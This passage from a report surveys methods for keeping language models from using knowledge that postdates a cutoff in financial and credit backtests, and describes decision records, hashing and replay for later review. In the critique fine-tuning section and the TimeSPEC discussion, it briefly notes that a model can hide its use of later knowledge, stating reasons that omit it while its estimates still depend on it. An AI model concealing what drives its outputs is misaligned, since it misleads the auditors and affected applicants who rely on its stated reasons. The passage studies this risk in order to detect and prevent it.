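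return = (β₁ − β₂) × earlier rating + β₂ × later rating + error

so β₂ is just the weight on the later model's rating when the earlier model's rating is also in the equation. Suppose two models of equal skill each misread some headlines, independently of each other. Averaging their ratings would cancel some of the mistakes, so both would get a positive weight even if neither knew anything about the future. A useful control would be to replace the 2024 version with one several years too old and see how much of the 26.4 points remains.

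A direct comparison of 28.3 with 33.0 avoids this problem. It suggests that later knowledge improved the DatedGPT signal by at most about a sixth, and some of that gain may come from the 2024 version being slightly better at processing text. PIT-4B is harder to interpret because its versions form a chain.

Kelly and colleagues found no advantage from later text when they used PIT-4B to represent news articles rather than prompting it for an opinion. They turned each article from January 2014 to May 2020 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A separate statistical method then learned from past returns how to build a portfolio from those numbers. Portfolios using the previous year's version had Sharpe ratios close to those using the final version. Portfolios using the restricted instruction-tuned model even earned a significant extra return over those using its unrestricted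 counterpart.

The disagreement probably comes from how the models were used. The models themselves cannot explain it, because Yan and colleagues found their largest premium with PIT-4B itself. When a model classifies whether news is good for a company, it can directly use what it has memorized about that company. When its embeddings are used instead, the memorized information helps only if it changes them in a way that the statistical method has already learned to connect with returns. A memory of one firm's shares soaring after one announcement is unlikely to do that. Kelly and colleagues similarly suggest that training on later text changes the embeddings without improving return forecasts.

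The tests also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Kelly and colleagues had about 77 monthly returns, while Yan and colleagues had tens of thousands of daily observations. With 77 months of returns, a Sharpe ratio near 1 has a standard error of about 0.4, so Kelly and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit from later knowledge.

Earlier results fit this explanation fairly well. Using embeddings, He and colleagues obtained a Sharpe ratio of 4.80 from ChronoBERT, a sister family of ChronoGPT, and 4.90 from the much larger Llama 3.1. The difference was not significant. When they prompted models for opinions, ChronoGPT reached 0.95 and the best unrestricted model 1.76. They infer that at least 54% of the apparent predictability remains without later knowledge. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from look-ahead, because a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained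 on later text reached only 0.38.

Brini's experiment shows that embeddings are unsafe for some purposes. His later models forecast returns no better than the ones available at the time. But in the chained family, a model trained on text from the year in question was better at finding the passage that answered an analyst's question, and extra training on old text did not produce the same gain. A language model that answered from those passages also gave better answers. A bank that uses an embedding model to search old files therefore needs a cutoff for that model as well.

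### What credit, hiring and parole would need

Nobody appears to have built a point-in-time model for lending, hiring or parole. The public model families would be poorly suited to the case files used in these decisions, partly because the files can be too long. PIT-4B and DatedGPT can process 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words, and a parole file can run to hundreds of pages.

Yearly cutoffs are also too coarse. For a loan decision in November 2020, the latest admissible version is trained on text up to December 2019, so it contains nothing about the pandemic, which every lender knew about when the decision was made. The analyst would have to add a dated summary of the year's news to each prompt, which uses up some of those 1,500 words. Monthly versions would help more.

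Developers would need training text from the field in its original wording, with the date it arrived. The closest template comes from Brini, who trained small models on earnings calls alone, with only 0.3 billion tokens available at the 2010 cutoff. These models found answers better than general models up to ten times their size. The calls provided dated training examples, because each analyst's question is paired with an executive's reply. Transcripts of parole hearings have the same form. Loan files mostly don't, so a lender would have to write examples using only what its staff knew at the time. Developers in both fields would also have to make sure the model doesn't reveal personal details from the records.

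A model like Brini's only turns text into numbers, so a separate scoring model would have to use those numbers to produce a decision. This is probably the most realistic design for a bank today, since it doesn't require a date-restricted model that can hold a conversation.

A backtest of a small restricted model is evidence about that model only, so it would not show the bank how a large general-purpose model would have performed on the same applications. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) mentions commercial point-in-time models from PiT-Inference, the largest of which has more than 500 billion parameters. Before relying on one, a lender should ask how the company dated its training text and where its instruction examples came from, and should have someone search both for material from after the cutoff date.

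## Making an already trained model keep to a cutoff

A bank that replays old decisions may prefer a large general-purpose model because date-restricted models are much weaker. The bank then has to keep the model's later knowledge out of the answers, and instructions alone do not do this reliably. Researchers have tried removing the names and dates that trigger recall, training the model further, adjusting its word probabilities as it writes, and checking each claim in its reasoning against dated sources.

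### Masking names and dates

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested masking on GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021. They asked the model whether a headline was good or bad news for a company's share price. A simulated trader then bet on a rise after good news and on a fall after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They repeated this with the company's name replaced by "Blahblahblah". Their program masked each headline in three steps:

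1. Remove endings such as "Inc" from the company's official name, and replace any stretch of the headline that closely matches what is left.
2. Look for shorter forms and initials, such as "Costco" or "IBM".
3. Replace up to 20 of the company's products and services, such as the Xbox, using a list from a Google database.

The table gives the average daily return in basis points.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked |
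|---|---|---|---|
| From the web, 6,723 companies | Covered by the training text | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| From Reuters, 678 large companies | Covered by the training text | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| From the web | After the training text | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| From Reuters | After the training text | 6.07 | 12.23 |

In the first two rows, the original headlines did worse than the masked ones, significantly so for Reuters. They should have done better if the model had simply remembered what each share did next. Glasserman and Lin conclude that names also cause distraction, meaning that a model's general impressions of a company interfere with its reading of the headline. GPT-3.5 rated Pfizer's $160 billion agreement to buy the drug maker Allergan as bad news for Allergan, but as good news once the name was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period. The deal collapsed six months later, which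 may have influenced the model. That would still be look-ahead, even though it made the forecast worse.

Comparing the two sets of returns gives only the sum of two effects:

original − masked = gain from look-ahead + effect of distraction

For Reuters headlines from the training period, the look-ahead and distraction effects sum to −3.10 points. Look-ahead might have added 1 point while distraction subtracted 4.10, or added 10 while distraction subtracted 13.10, so the sum doesn't show that the model remembered little.

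Masking also leaves many clues. The program hid only the company in question, so the masked Allergan headline would still have named Pfizer and the price. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could identify companies from masked earnings calls, and newer models can identify them from masked news. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models picked the right company from four candidates in 62–74% of masked news items, against 28% for a guess made without reading the text. The paper adds that identifying a company makes it possible to remember its returns, but is not the same as remembering them.

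One precaution is to test each masked text before using it. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a language model tries to guess the company, its industry and the date, and the text passes only if the model guesses neither the company nor the date correctly. The check is sensible, but a stronger model might identify a company or date that this one missed. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanges names between texts instead of blanking them out. That could replace one distraction with another, since the model also has learned associations with the substituted company.

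A loan file would be hard to mask well. Even without the date and the applicant's name and employer, a model could infer the year from the interest rate and the rent. Removing those figures too would take away evidence that the bank properly used.

### Fine-tuning on critiques

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Ding and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on correct answers is not enough, because whether an answer is correct depends on the cutoff. "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable with a cutoff in 2023 but not with one in 2020. Training only on acceptable answers gives the model no examples of leaked answers or explanations of what is wrong with them.

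The model is instead trained to criticize answers. Each training example consists of a question, a cutoff, a candidate answer and a critique written by GPT-5.4. In one example, the question is when rescuers freed twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand, and the cutoff is 10 June 2018. The candidate answer is the true date, 10 July 2018. The critique explains that nobody could have known this in June and that the answer should have been "I don't know". It ends with the verdict "wrong".

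Each question about a date appears in twelve versions, which combine three cutoffs (1, 14 and 30 days before the event), two wordings of the cutoff and two positions for it. A second kind of task is to list five facts about a topic. In one example, the topic is the 2020 Olympics and the cutoff is 1 January 2020. The critique accepts that organizers had scheduled the opening ceremony for July but rejects the statement that the torch relay "began" in March.

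Write x for the question, t for the cutoff, y for the candidate answer and c for the critique. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss = −log p(c | x, t, y; θ)

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the critique that GPT-5.4 wrote. The critique puts its explanation before its verdict, so the model learns to base the verdict on the explanation. After training, the model answers questions without writing a critique first.

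The table compares two Qwen models before training, after training to imitate correct answers, and after training on critiques. For facts, accuracy is the share of statements that were true and available by the cutoff.

| Model and training | Leaked dates | Leaked facts | Accuracy of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
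| Qwen2.5-7B, critiques | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, correct answers | 20.75% | 16.32% | 71.01% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, critiques | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

Ding and colleagues report that leakage fell by an average of 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger. Each average combines a very large fall on dates with a much smaller one on facts. For the smaller model, leakage fell by 76.00 points on dates and 7.78 on facts, and about one in seven of its facts still came from after the cutoff.

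The result for dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because every cutoff came before the event and "I don't know" was always the right answer. A model that had learned to decline all such questions, whatever the cutoff, would leak nothing. Asking about the cave rescue with a cutoff in August 2018 would test for this, because the model should then give the date. Ding and colleagues report no such test. The lack of cutoffs after the event may also explain why imitation did poorly, since a model can hardly learn how answers depend on the cutoff if the answer never changes.

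The facts are better evidence because a model earns no credit for accuracy by refusing to answer. When critiques checked only whether a statement was true, not whether it was available by the cutoff, 22.01% of the smaller model's facts were leaks, about the same as with no training. So the model learned something about time from the critiques that also checked availability. Accuracy also rose, although some of the facts became rather thin. For example, when asked about Emma Watson as of January 2011, the trained model stated that she was 20 years old and a British actress.

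It is unclear how well this training would carry over to other tasks. When the smaller model was trained on one way of stating the cutoff and tested on another, it leaked 16–19% of facts, not far below the 22% it leaked without the training. Ding and colleagues did not test finance or law, or measure whether the training harmed unrelated skills.

The bigger problem for a bank is that these tests count only the later facts that appear in a model's answers. A model could learn to leave out the pandemic and still rate restaurant owners as risky because of it. The paper lists hiding the use of future knowledge as a possible misuse of such training.

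### Adjusting word probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Changing the scores before the model picks a token can make memorized facts less likely to appear, without changing the model's weights.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small models. They fine-tune one on text to forget and the other on text to keep. If L, F and K are the scores from the large model, the "forget" model and the "keep" model, the new score for each token is

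L + α(K − F)

where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this means

new probability ∝ P_L × (P_K / P_F)^α

Suppose we ask which company Microsoft might buy in 2022, with the end of 2021 as the cutoff. The figures here are invented, and we treat each name as one token.

| Possible answer | Large model | "Forget" model | "Keep" model | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activision | 80% | 90% | 30% | 16% |
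| Another company | 20% | 10% | 70% | 84% |

The "forget" model was trained on reports of the Activision deal, so it gives that name a much higher probability than the "keep" model does. The adjustment multiplies Activision's probability of 0.8 by one third and the other company's 0.2 by seven, then rescales them to add up to 1. A second version of the method bans the k tokens whose probability under the "forget" model is highest relative to the "keep" model.

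Merchant and Levy tested both versions on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, alongside two 4-billion-parameter models. From 294 large American mergers, they kept 41 that the large model could recall and the small one mostly could not. Both versions significantly reduced how often the large model output the true target's name. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 77.94 to 77.58 with the first version and to 75.09 with the second. By their formula, the small models add about 30% to the computation needed to run the large one.

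This is good evidence that the method can suppress a chosen list of facts, but a backtest requires the model to forget everything that became available after a date, including events that nobody thought to list. The paper's other finance test doesn't show that the method can do this. It reduced Gemma's preference for an airline that had done well by forgetting reports from 2014–2016 and keeping reports from 2022–2024, whereas a backtest must keep the older information and forget the newer. The method is also sensitive to format. If the small models tend to begin an answer with a ticker symbol and the large model begins with a company name, the difference between the small models' scores is mostly noise.

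Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, avoid the small models by running one model on two prompts. The first contains the price data for a company on a given date and asks whether to buy, sell or hold. The second leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what it knows. Their method, FinCAD, then uses the score

D + α(D − M)

where D is the score with the data and M is the score from memory.

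FinCAD chooses α separately for each company and date. It has the model complete the phrase "After [date], [company] stock went" and measures how confidently the model favours "up" or "down". α is larger when that confidence is higher than usual for the company and when it varies a lot between dates. If the model is equally confident about Nvidia on every date, that probably reflects only a general bias in Nvidia's favour, so α is small. If the model is no more confident than usual, α is zero.

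To test the method, Li and colleagues had eleven models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020, which the models' training text covered, and again in 2025, which it did not. If memory distorts the earlier results, removing it should bring the two rankings closer together. They averaged the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, over all 330 ways of choosing seven of the eleven models.

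| Method in 2010–2020 | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Masking names | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction not to use later knowledge | 0.482 |

The 330 groups overlap so much that they amount to one test of eleven models. The improvement depends on just one of those models, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second in 2010–2020 without FinCAD but seventh in 2025. If we leave that model out and recalculate from the published Sharpe ratios, FinCAD lowers the correlation from about 0.94 to 0.89. One year of trading is also a noisy standard for ranking models.

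Results on single companies suggest that FinCAD does act on the model's memory. For five very large companies in 2010–2020, it cut Qwen2.5-14B's returns by an average of 45%, compared with 27% for a medium-sized company and 1% for a small one. We would expect this pattern if the model remembers large companies best. But Llama 3.1's average return on the five large companies rose by 26.5%, mostly because of Apple.

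In 2025, FinCAD left Phi-4's trades in the five large companies unchanged because α was zero every day. This shows that the method can switch itself off, but it doesn't show that the method is harmless when it is on. On general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, average changes for five models ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3. One model lost 21.3 points on school mathematics problems.

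Subtraction can also go too far. If a model remembers that a share price rose, a large α pushes it away from buying. Its decision then still depends on the later price, but in the opposite direction, so it fails Fonseca's comparison of two worlds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FinCAD only partially removes memory's influence and that there is no true value to check α against.

### Checking each claim against dated sources

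TimeSPEC, from Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, leaves the model alone and checks its reasoning instead. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches for evidence with a date filter and drafts a prediction with reasons.
2. A second model splits the reasons into separate claims and establishes when each became public.
3. If any claim is too late, the first model writes a new prediction, using the claims that passed and further searches.
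4. The second model checks the new reasons.
5. The model makes its final prediction from the claims that passed.

The check uses availability time, not reference time. For example, a basketball player's average for the 2018–19 season became available only when the season ended in April 2019. The system accepts definitions and rejects statements of the outcome without searching. For most other claims, it checks whether the stated date is plausible and searches for a source if it is not.

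Those searches matter because models sometimes give later facts an earlier date. One question, with a cutoff of 1 September 2018, was whether regulators would punish Elon Musk for a tweet about taking Tesla private. The model cited his settlement with the regulator and dated it to late August, but a search showed that he settled on 29 September.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much late claims contribute to a prediction. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. A claim's Shapley value φ is the average change in the prediction when that claim is added, over every order in which the claims could be added. The measure is then

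weighted leakage = (sum of |φ| for late claims) / (sum of |φ| for all claims)

Suppose a model estimates our loan applicant's risk of default from two claims. Claim A, that her income fell in 2024, was available on 3 March 2025. Claim B, that her café closed in 2026, was not. With invented figures, the model's estimates are:

| Claims the model receives | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
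| A only | 20% |
| B only | 60% |
| Both | 64% |

Adding A raises the estimate by 10 points if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 7. Adding B raises it by 50 or 44 points, so its value is 47. Weighted leakage is 47 / (7 + 47) = 87%, although only half the claims are late. In the question about Musk, four of seven claims were late, but they carried only 46% of the weight.

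The calculation can understate how much claim B matters. The estimates come from the same model that made the prediction, and that model still contains information from after the cutoff. If its training data showed that the café closed, it may estimate a high risk even without B.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The models could have learned the answers to 1,942 questions in training, while the other 827 were settled too late. They conclude that search and checking are both necessary. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3.5-35B, the effect varied between tasks. Each cell gives weighted leakage, followed by a performance score from 0 to 1.

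| Method | Court rulings | Basketball salaries | Share rankings, December 2019 to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 11.7%, 0.815 | 58.5%, 0.635 | 26.0%, 0.704 |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 32.5%, 0.835 | 61.7%, 0.889 | 73.3%, 0.724 |
| Checking without search | 5.6%, 0.813 | 11.3%, 0.555 | 10.2%, 0.602 |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9%, 0.818 | 12.8%, 0.695 | 12.2%, 0.613 |

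TimeSPEC leaks far less than search alone, but on all three tasks it leaks slightly more than checking without search. The benefit of adding search in this experiment was therefore better predictions, mainly of salaries.

Zhang and colleagues treat the drop in the share-ranking score, from 0.704 to 0.613, as a correction that shows how well an honest forecaster would have done. But the lower score could overstate or understate that forecaster's performance. The check can make a model worse than a forecaster of the time. For Kevin Durant's 2019 contract, TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million a year, and he got $41.06 million. Yet an admissible claim in another method's answer put the maximum salary for a player of his experience at about $39.9 million.

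It can also leave the model with knowledge that no forecaster had. In one case, TimeSPEC ranked the vaccine maker Moderna first among five health companies for the six months from December 2019. All the reasons it gave were available by then, including Moderna's strong recovery in 2019, and its weighted leakage was zero. A model that remembered the pandemic would also rank Moderna first, and could find the same reasons. The final step tells the model to use only the approved evidence, which is another instruction to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that such instructions can remove later events from a model's reasoning without removing their effect on its forecasts.

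### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What a good result shows | What happens to later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The input text | A tester could not identify the company or date | It stays, with fewer cues to trigger it |
| Critique fine-tuning | The weights, and critiques from a stronger model | The model states fewer later facts | It stays, but appears less often in answers |
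| Merchant and Levy's method | The large model's token scores, two small models, and text to forget and keep | The model names fewer of the chosen facts | It stays in the weights, with less effect on the output |
| FinCAD | Token scores, and a calibration for each model and company | Earlier and later results agree better | The same |
| TimeSPEC | Ordinary access to a model, and web search | The stated reasons were available in time | It stays, with no check on its unstated effects |

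No method in the table proves that a decision would have been the same if later events had gone differently. Even fine-tuning, the only one that changes the model's weights, trains the model to recognize late information, not to forget it. Zhang and colleagues write that leaked information is "blocked" rather than "removed".

Of these methods, a bank that rents a model through a text-only interface can use only masking and TimeSPEC. Combining the two makes sense for documents, since masking weakens the cues and TimeSPEC's claim check catches facts that the model states anyway. But TimeSPEC's web searches need names and dates, so the bank would have to run the searches separately and mask the results before the model reads them. It would also have to avoid sending a private applicant's details to a search engine.

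A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can see token scores. It would need to recalibrate FinCAD, whose probe is a question about whether a share price went up or down, because almost no borrower has a share price. The bank could ask about employment in a town or industry instead, but nobody appears to have tried this.

The bank should judge any method by the model's final risk estimates, not its explanations. If the date stays in the file, the bank can use the date-swapping test from the section on detecting later knowledge. In that section's example, the later date added 4 more points of risk for restaurant owners than for nurses. If that difference remains after the bank applies the method, the pandemic still affects the model's estimates, even if the explanations no longer mention it. If the difference disappears, the method may have worked for that event, but the bank would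 need to repeat the test on other shocks before trusting the backtest.

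## Decision records and later review

A decision record is the saved copy of a model's inputs and outputs on the decision date. A bank that keeps one has much less to reconstruct later, because it doesn't have to filter old web searches or remove knowledge of the pandemic from a newer model. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that someone with only this record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, work it out again and challenge it.

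### What to store

| What to store | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each input's value, source and availability time | Check that it had arrived by the decision date |
| A list of items in the file that the model did not read | Separate what the bank had from what it used |
| The search queries and the full text of retrieved documents | Read the pages as they were before later edits |
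| Notes that the model carried over from earlier sessions | Trace a belief back to where it came from |
| Model version, prompt, settings and decision threshold | Rerun the decision |
| The output, including any raw score | Compare it with the rerun |
| The reasons, and who approved or overrode the output | Compare them with later explanations |

A decision record can easily leave out notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. In an invented example from *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a trading agent reads a falsified headline on Day 1 and stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is good. It buys shares on Day 3 and again on Day 5. A record containing only Day 5's news would omit the headline that led to that day's purchase.

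The same survey lists ten kinds of information that a reviewer needs, and reports no study of trading agents that records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The studies most often record the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind of evidence. They least often record whether the agent makes the same decision when given identical inputs.

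Some systems keep a digest, a short code calculated from a file, instead of the file itself. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes a framework, Faramesh, whose records must contain the action, the policy version and a digest of the system's state. A digest can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can recover the file from it, so the bank has to keep both.

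### Hashes and timestamps

A bank could quietly edit a record after a complaint. A hash, which is the usual kind of digest, makes this detectable, because changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different code. But a bank that edits the file can also calculate a new hash, so somebody outside the bank has to vouch for the old one. A trusted timestamp works like this:

1. The bank calculates the record's hash as soon as the decision is made.
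2. It sends the hash to a timestamping authority, an outside company that never sees the applicant's data.
3. The authority adds the current time and signs the two together.
4. Years later, a reviewer hashes the stored record again, compares the result with the signed hash and checks the signature.

If the hashes match, the record existed in exactly this form by the signed time s. Everything in it must therefore have been available by then:

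a(x) ≤ s for every item x in the record

Time-stamped decision records help with wrong arrival dates, which the pipeline checks could not detect. A missed payment that first reached the bank on 14 March cannot be in a record stamped on 3 March, even if a programmer later gives the payment an earlier date.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a paper on AI that coordinates medical care, hashes the inputs before the system proposes an action. A second component then checks the proposal against the information the system had at that moment. This order is safer than a single hash at the end, which would leave time to add or drop an input.

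A timestamp does not show that a record is true, or that it is the only one. A bank could stamp two versions with different reasons and later produce the more convenient one. Numbering the records and linking their hashes makes this harder. Each hash then also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes or reorders old records, the later hashes no longer match. But the chain still looks valid if someone deletes records from the end, as *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges of its own log. The bank can detect such deletions by having the authority stamp the latest hash and the record count every evening. Hashes cannot reveal decisions that staff never recorded.

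### Why a newer model cannot replay an old decision

A replay runs the same model, with the same settings, on the stored inputs. Running a newer model on the old file shows only what the newer model would decide, perhaps using knowledge from after the original decision. A 2026 model's decision on our applicant would therefore neither confirm nor refute the refusal of March 2025.

A vendor may update or withdraw a model that a bank rents, but a bank that runs an open model can keep a copy of the weights.

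Even the same model can give different answers to the same request, including when developers remove deliberate randomness by making it always choose the most probable next token. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The rounding then differs slightly, which can be enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses.

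Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this dependence on batches and got identical outputs from a small Qwen model in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5%. The slowdown would hardly matter for replaying a few disputed cases, but the bank would also have to make its original decisions this way, because it cannot recover the batch that a request shared. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI provides a code called a system fingerprint to help users notice changes to its systems. The bank should store this code too.

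When an exact replay is impossible, the reviewer can run the stored file 100 times on the original model. If 97 runs end in refusal, the stored refusal is typical of that model. If only 55 do, the decision depended largely on chance, and the applicant has a fair complaint even if every input was admissible.

Ordinary scoring models are easier to replay. Tiwari saved the model, the steps that prepare its inputs, the explanation tool, the decision threshold and the calibrator, then reloaded them to check the outputs. The calibrator, which turns raw scores into realistic probabilities, cut the average gap between predicted and actual default rates on the test loans from 0.29 to 0.06, so a bank that kept the model but lost the calibrator could not reproduce its risk estimates.

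### What the law requires

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, requires lenders to keep credit applications and the information they used to evaluate them. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended from 21 July 2026, still has a section on this duty.

California's rules for employers are in the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). The Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives their effective date as 1 October 2025.

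The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). The companies that provide these systems must keep the logs (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and so must the organisations that use them (European Commission, *Article 26*). These requirements do not apply yet because amendments published in 2026 postponed them (EUR-Lex).

| | Regulation B | California | EU AI Act |
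|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Credit applications | Employers with five or more employees | High-risk systems, including those for hiring and for scoring people's credit |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force | Applies from 2 December 2027 to hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products |
| What to keep | The application, other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the stated reasons | Applications, selection criteria, the data an automated system used or produced, and data used to customise it for the employer | Logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring |
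| How long | 25 months after the notice, or usually 12 for business credit | Four years from the record or the personnel action, whichever is later | At least six months, though financial institutions follow financial services law |
| What it does not require | Availability times, model version, timestamps from outside | The same | The same, and no list of inputs except for remote biometric identification |

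Under Regulation B, a lender whose computer decides solely from items that staff have entered from a written application may keep only those items. Lenders may also keep some information that they were not allowed to use, so a document's presence in the file does not prove that it influenced the decision.

The required retention periods can end before anyone knows how a decision turned out. A lender that predicts default within 24 months is free to delete the applications about one month after it learns the last outcomes. Hiring logs kept for only six months would be deleted long before an employer could tell whether its recruits had stayed for two years.

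The European rules also have a large gap for older systems. They cover a hiring tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### Showing evidence in stages

Saved judgements also let an organisation control the order in which people and models see evidence. For example, a federal agency that may not ask for a criminal record before a conditional offer can first save a timestamped recommendation based on the application. After making the offer, it can give the record to a different person, or a fresh session of the model, and ask only whether the record justifies withdrawing the offer.

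California's employment rules similarly require a form that asks about race, sex or national origin to be separate or detachable from the application. Employers must also keep these details about the people they hire apart from the main personnel file.

Forensic scientists have a stricter version called sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions let the analyst revise the first reading, within limits, but require a record of the change. Working in this order prevents the analyst from finding features in a poor sample only because the suspect has them. The FBI made that mistake in 2004, when it linked an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. The Justice Department's inspector general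 later found that examiners had reasoned backward from Mayfield's prints to features in the blurred Madrid print.

Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian tested the effect of context in 2011 with a DNA mixture from a rape case. The original analysts, who knew that another defendant had implicated the suspect, had concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Of 17 analysts who were not told this, 12 excluded him, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original result. The 17 worked at a different laboratory, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment shows the problem that sequential unmasking is meant to solve, but it did not test how well the procedure works.

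A review panel can use the same order, judging the decision before learning the outcome. Someone outside the panel prepares the file as it stood on the decision date and mixes in cases that turned out well. The panel members write down whether each decision was reasonable. After learning the outcome, they may reopen their verdict only if they can point to something in the original file that they had missed. Knowing the outcome can change how reviewers judge a decision. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues found that when they changed an injury in a case description from temporary to permanent, the share of anaesthetists' ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

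### Reasons written after the event

When an American court reviews a federal agency's decision, it considers the grounds the agency gave at the time. Brandes explains that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones, which courts distrust as "post hoc rationalization".

Reasons recorded after a decision can mislead even when nobody is lying. A loan officer who had three weak reasons for a refusal will probably remember best the one that later events confirmed. An account written afterwards may be accurate, but Brandes argues that a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. One of his proposed checks is therefore how much time passed between the decision and the record.

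Writing the reasons down immediately keeps later facts out of them, but does not make them true or useful. Brandes made 164 copies of invented decision records and put one defect in each copy. A format check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank. Of 25 real notices in which online platforms explained restricting content, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule.

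Reviewers can test a model's stated reason for a decision by rerunning the model with one factor changed. No such test exists for a loan officer, so the officer's notes from the day of the decision are usually the best evidence available.

### A disputed refusal

Suppose the bank refused our applicant on 3 March 2025. In December 2026, she complains that it did so because of a card payment that she had in fact made on time. The refusal letter of 20 March gives two reasons: her debts are high for her income, and she missed a payment to another lender. The bank produces this record, with invented figures:

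| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 48,112 |
| Inputs, with arrival dates | Tax assessment, October 2024; credit-bureau file, 14 February 2025; household budget, 3 March 2025 |
| Latest card payment in the bureau file | January, paid |
| Model | Scoring model 7.2 and its calibrator, with refusal at a risk of 23% or more |
| Output | 26% risk of default, refuse |
| Reason | Debts high for income |
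| Outside timestamp | 3 March 2025, 15:11 |

An auditor hashes the record and gets the same code that the authority signed, and the records before and after it fit the chain. Everything in the record was therefore available by 15:11 on 3 March. The auditor also checks for debts past the legal age limits and finds none.

The saved model and calibrator give 26% again. The bank also offers a 31% risk estimate from its 2026 model, but the auditor excludes it because that model's training data includes defaults from after March 2025.

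The auditor then checks the reasons given in the letter. The bank learned of the missed payment on 14 March, 11 days after the refusal, so the missed payment cannot have been a reason. The applicant's debts did affect the result, because lowering them to the average for approved applicants, with everything else unchanged, reduces the estimated risk to 17%, which is below the threshold.

Two loan officers who know nothing about the complaint then read the stored inputs and the lending policy of the time. Both write that the refusal was within the policy, though one adds that it was close. They learn only afterward that the bureau corrected the card record in April 2025 and that the applicant's café closed in 2026. The branch manager says the closure proves the bank right. The officers keep their verdict because they find nothing in the stored file that they had overlooked.

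The auditor finds that the bank refused the loan on admissible evidence and that the applicant's debts were a genuine reason. But the letter also gave a reason that the bank did not have on 3 March, which breaks Regulation B. The applicant had not missed the payment, as she said, but the alleged missed payment did not cause the refusal. The bank has to correct its notice, and if she applies again, it should decide on her current file, including the bureau's correction.

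If the bank had kept only what Regulation B requires, the auditor might have reached a different finding. The file could have held both bureau updates without their arrival dates. Since the disputed payment fell due on 20 February, the auditor would probably have assumed that the bank knew about it on 3 March and accepted both reasons. If the applicant had complained after 20 April 2027, the bank could lawfully have destroyed the file already.
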